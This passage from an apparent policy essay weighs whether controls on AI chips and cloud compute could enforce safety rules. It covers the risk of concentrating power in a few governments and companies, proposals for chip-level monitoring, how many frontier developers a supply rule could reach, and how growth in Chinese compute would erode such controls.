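Governments also have mixed motives. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would take 25% of the revenue from sales of H200 chips to China. A government that earns money from sales has a reason to approve them. The controls have also loosened and tightened with trade talks as well as with evidence about the chips. Developers would have to expect similar shifts in any safety rule that one government could change by itself.

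### Does control of chips give too much power to a few?

Anyone who can deny compute to a reckless developer can also deny it to a political opponent or a commercial rival. Gomes argues that restrictions without alternatives deepen the world's dependence on a few cloud companies and countries. He cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered graphics processors. Together, the United States and China had 49 regions with these processors, almost as many as the 52 in all other countries. He also expects restrictions to push some users towards smugglers and less careful providers, where inspectors see less.

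The November rule shows how controls can favour incumbents. Companies based in the United States can ship chips to their own data centres in the five added countries without a new licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while local companies cannot. Requiring expensive paperwork for every large order would similarly cost OpenAI much less, relative to its size, than a new competitor. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the November rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres.

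Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting customers' privacy and reviewing the rules regularly. A high threshold would also spare most start-ups, at least until better training methods forced regulators to lower it. Gomes would instead leave open weights widely available and monitor compliance through safeguards in the chips, probably with an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If governments restrict access, he expects subsidised access to monitored cloud computing to keep more users where auditors can see them.

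Another reply is that a few companies already control most compute. Without a rule, Amazon or Google can refuse a customer for almost any commercial reason, subject to contracts and competition law. A law with published criteria, a right of appeal and a duty to treat customers equally could give developers more protection than they have now. This is a fair answer to the worry about companies, but a weaker one to the worry about governments. The US government has used its control over chips mainly to stay ahead, so other countries have good reason to doubt that it would apply a safety rule as strictly to its own developers as to theirs. Shared control would make the rule more credible, but several governments would act more slowly than one.

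### How many developers could a supply rule reach?

By the looser standard in the first section, six developers are at the frontier, and five of them are American. The US government could regulate those five directly or through their supply of chips and cloud computing. A supply rule would add an early check on large orders and a quick way to penalize violations. The sixth developer, Moonshot, is beyond direct American regulation. A supply rule could slow its future training but wouldn't stop it from using what it already has.

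The rule's reach looks similar when measured by hardware. Companies outside China owned almost 95% of AI compute at the end of 2025. That is an upper limit on what the United States and its partners could supervise, because it includes chips in countries that might not cooperate and chips diverted by smugglers and front companies. The rule would be most effective against a new, unknown developer, which probably has no chip factory and would need a very large order to catch up. It would reach hardly anyone who only modifies or runs downloaded models.

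China's chip production is likely to determine how long chip controls remain effective. If Chinese companies tripled their compute every year while everyone else doubled theirs, the Chinese share of the world's compute would rise from 5% to about 15% in three years and 29% in five. Well before the five years were up, Chinese developers could probably train frontier models without foreign suppliers, and a rule that depended on refusing them chips would no longer constrain them. The United States and its partners therefore have more to offer China now in return for joining a common rule than they are likely to have in five years.
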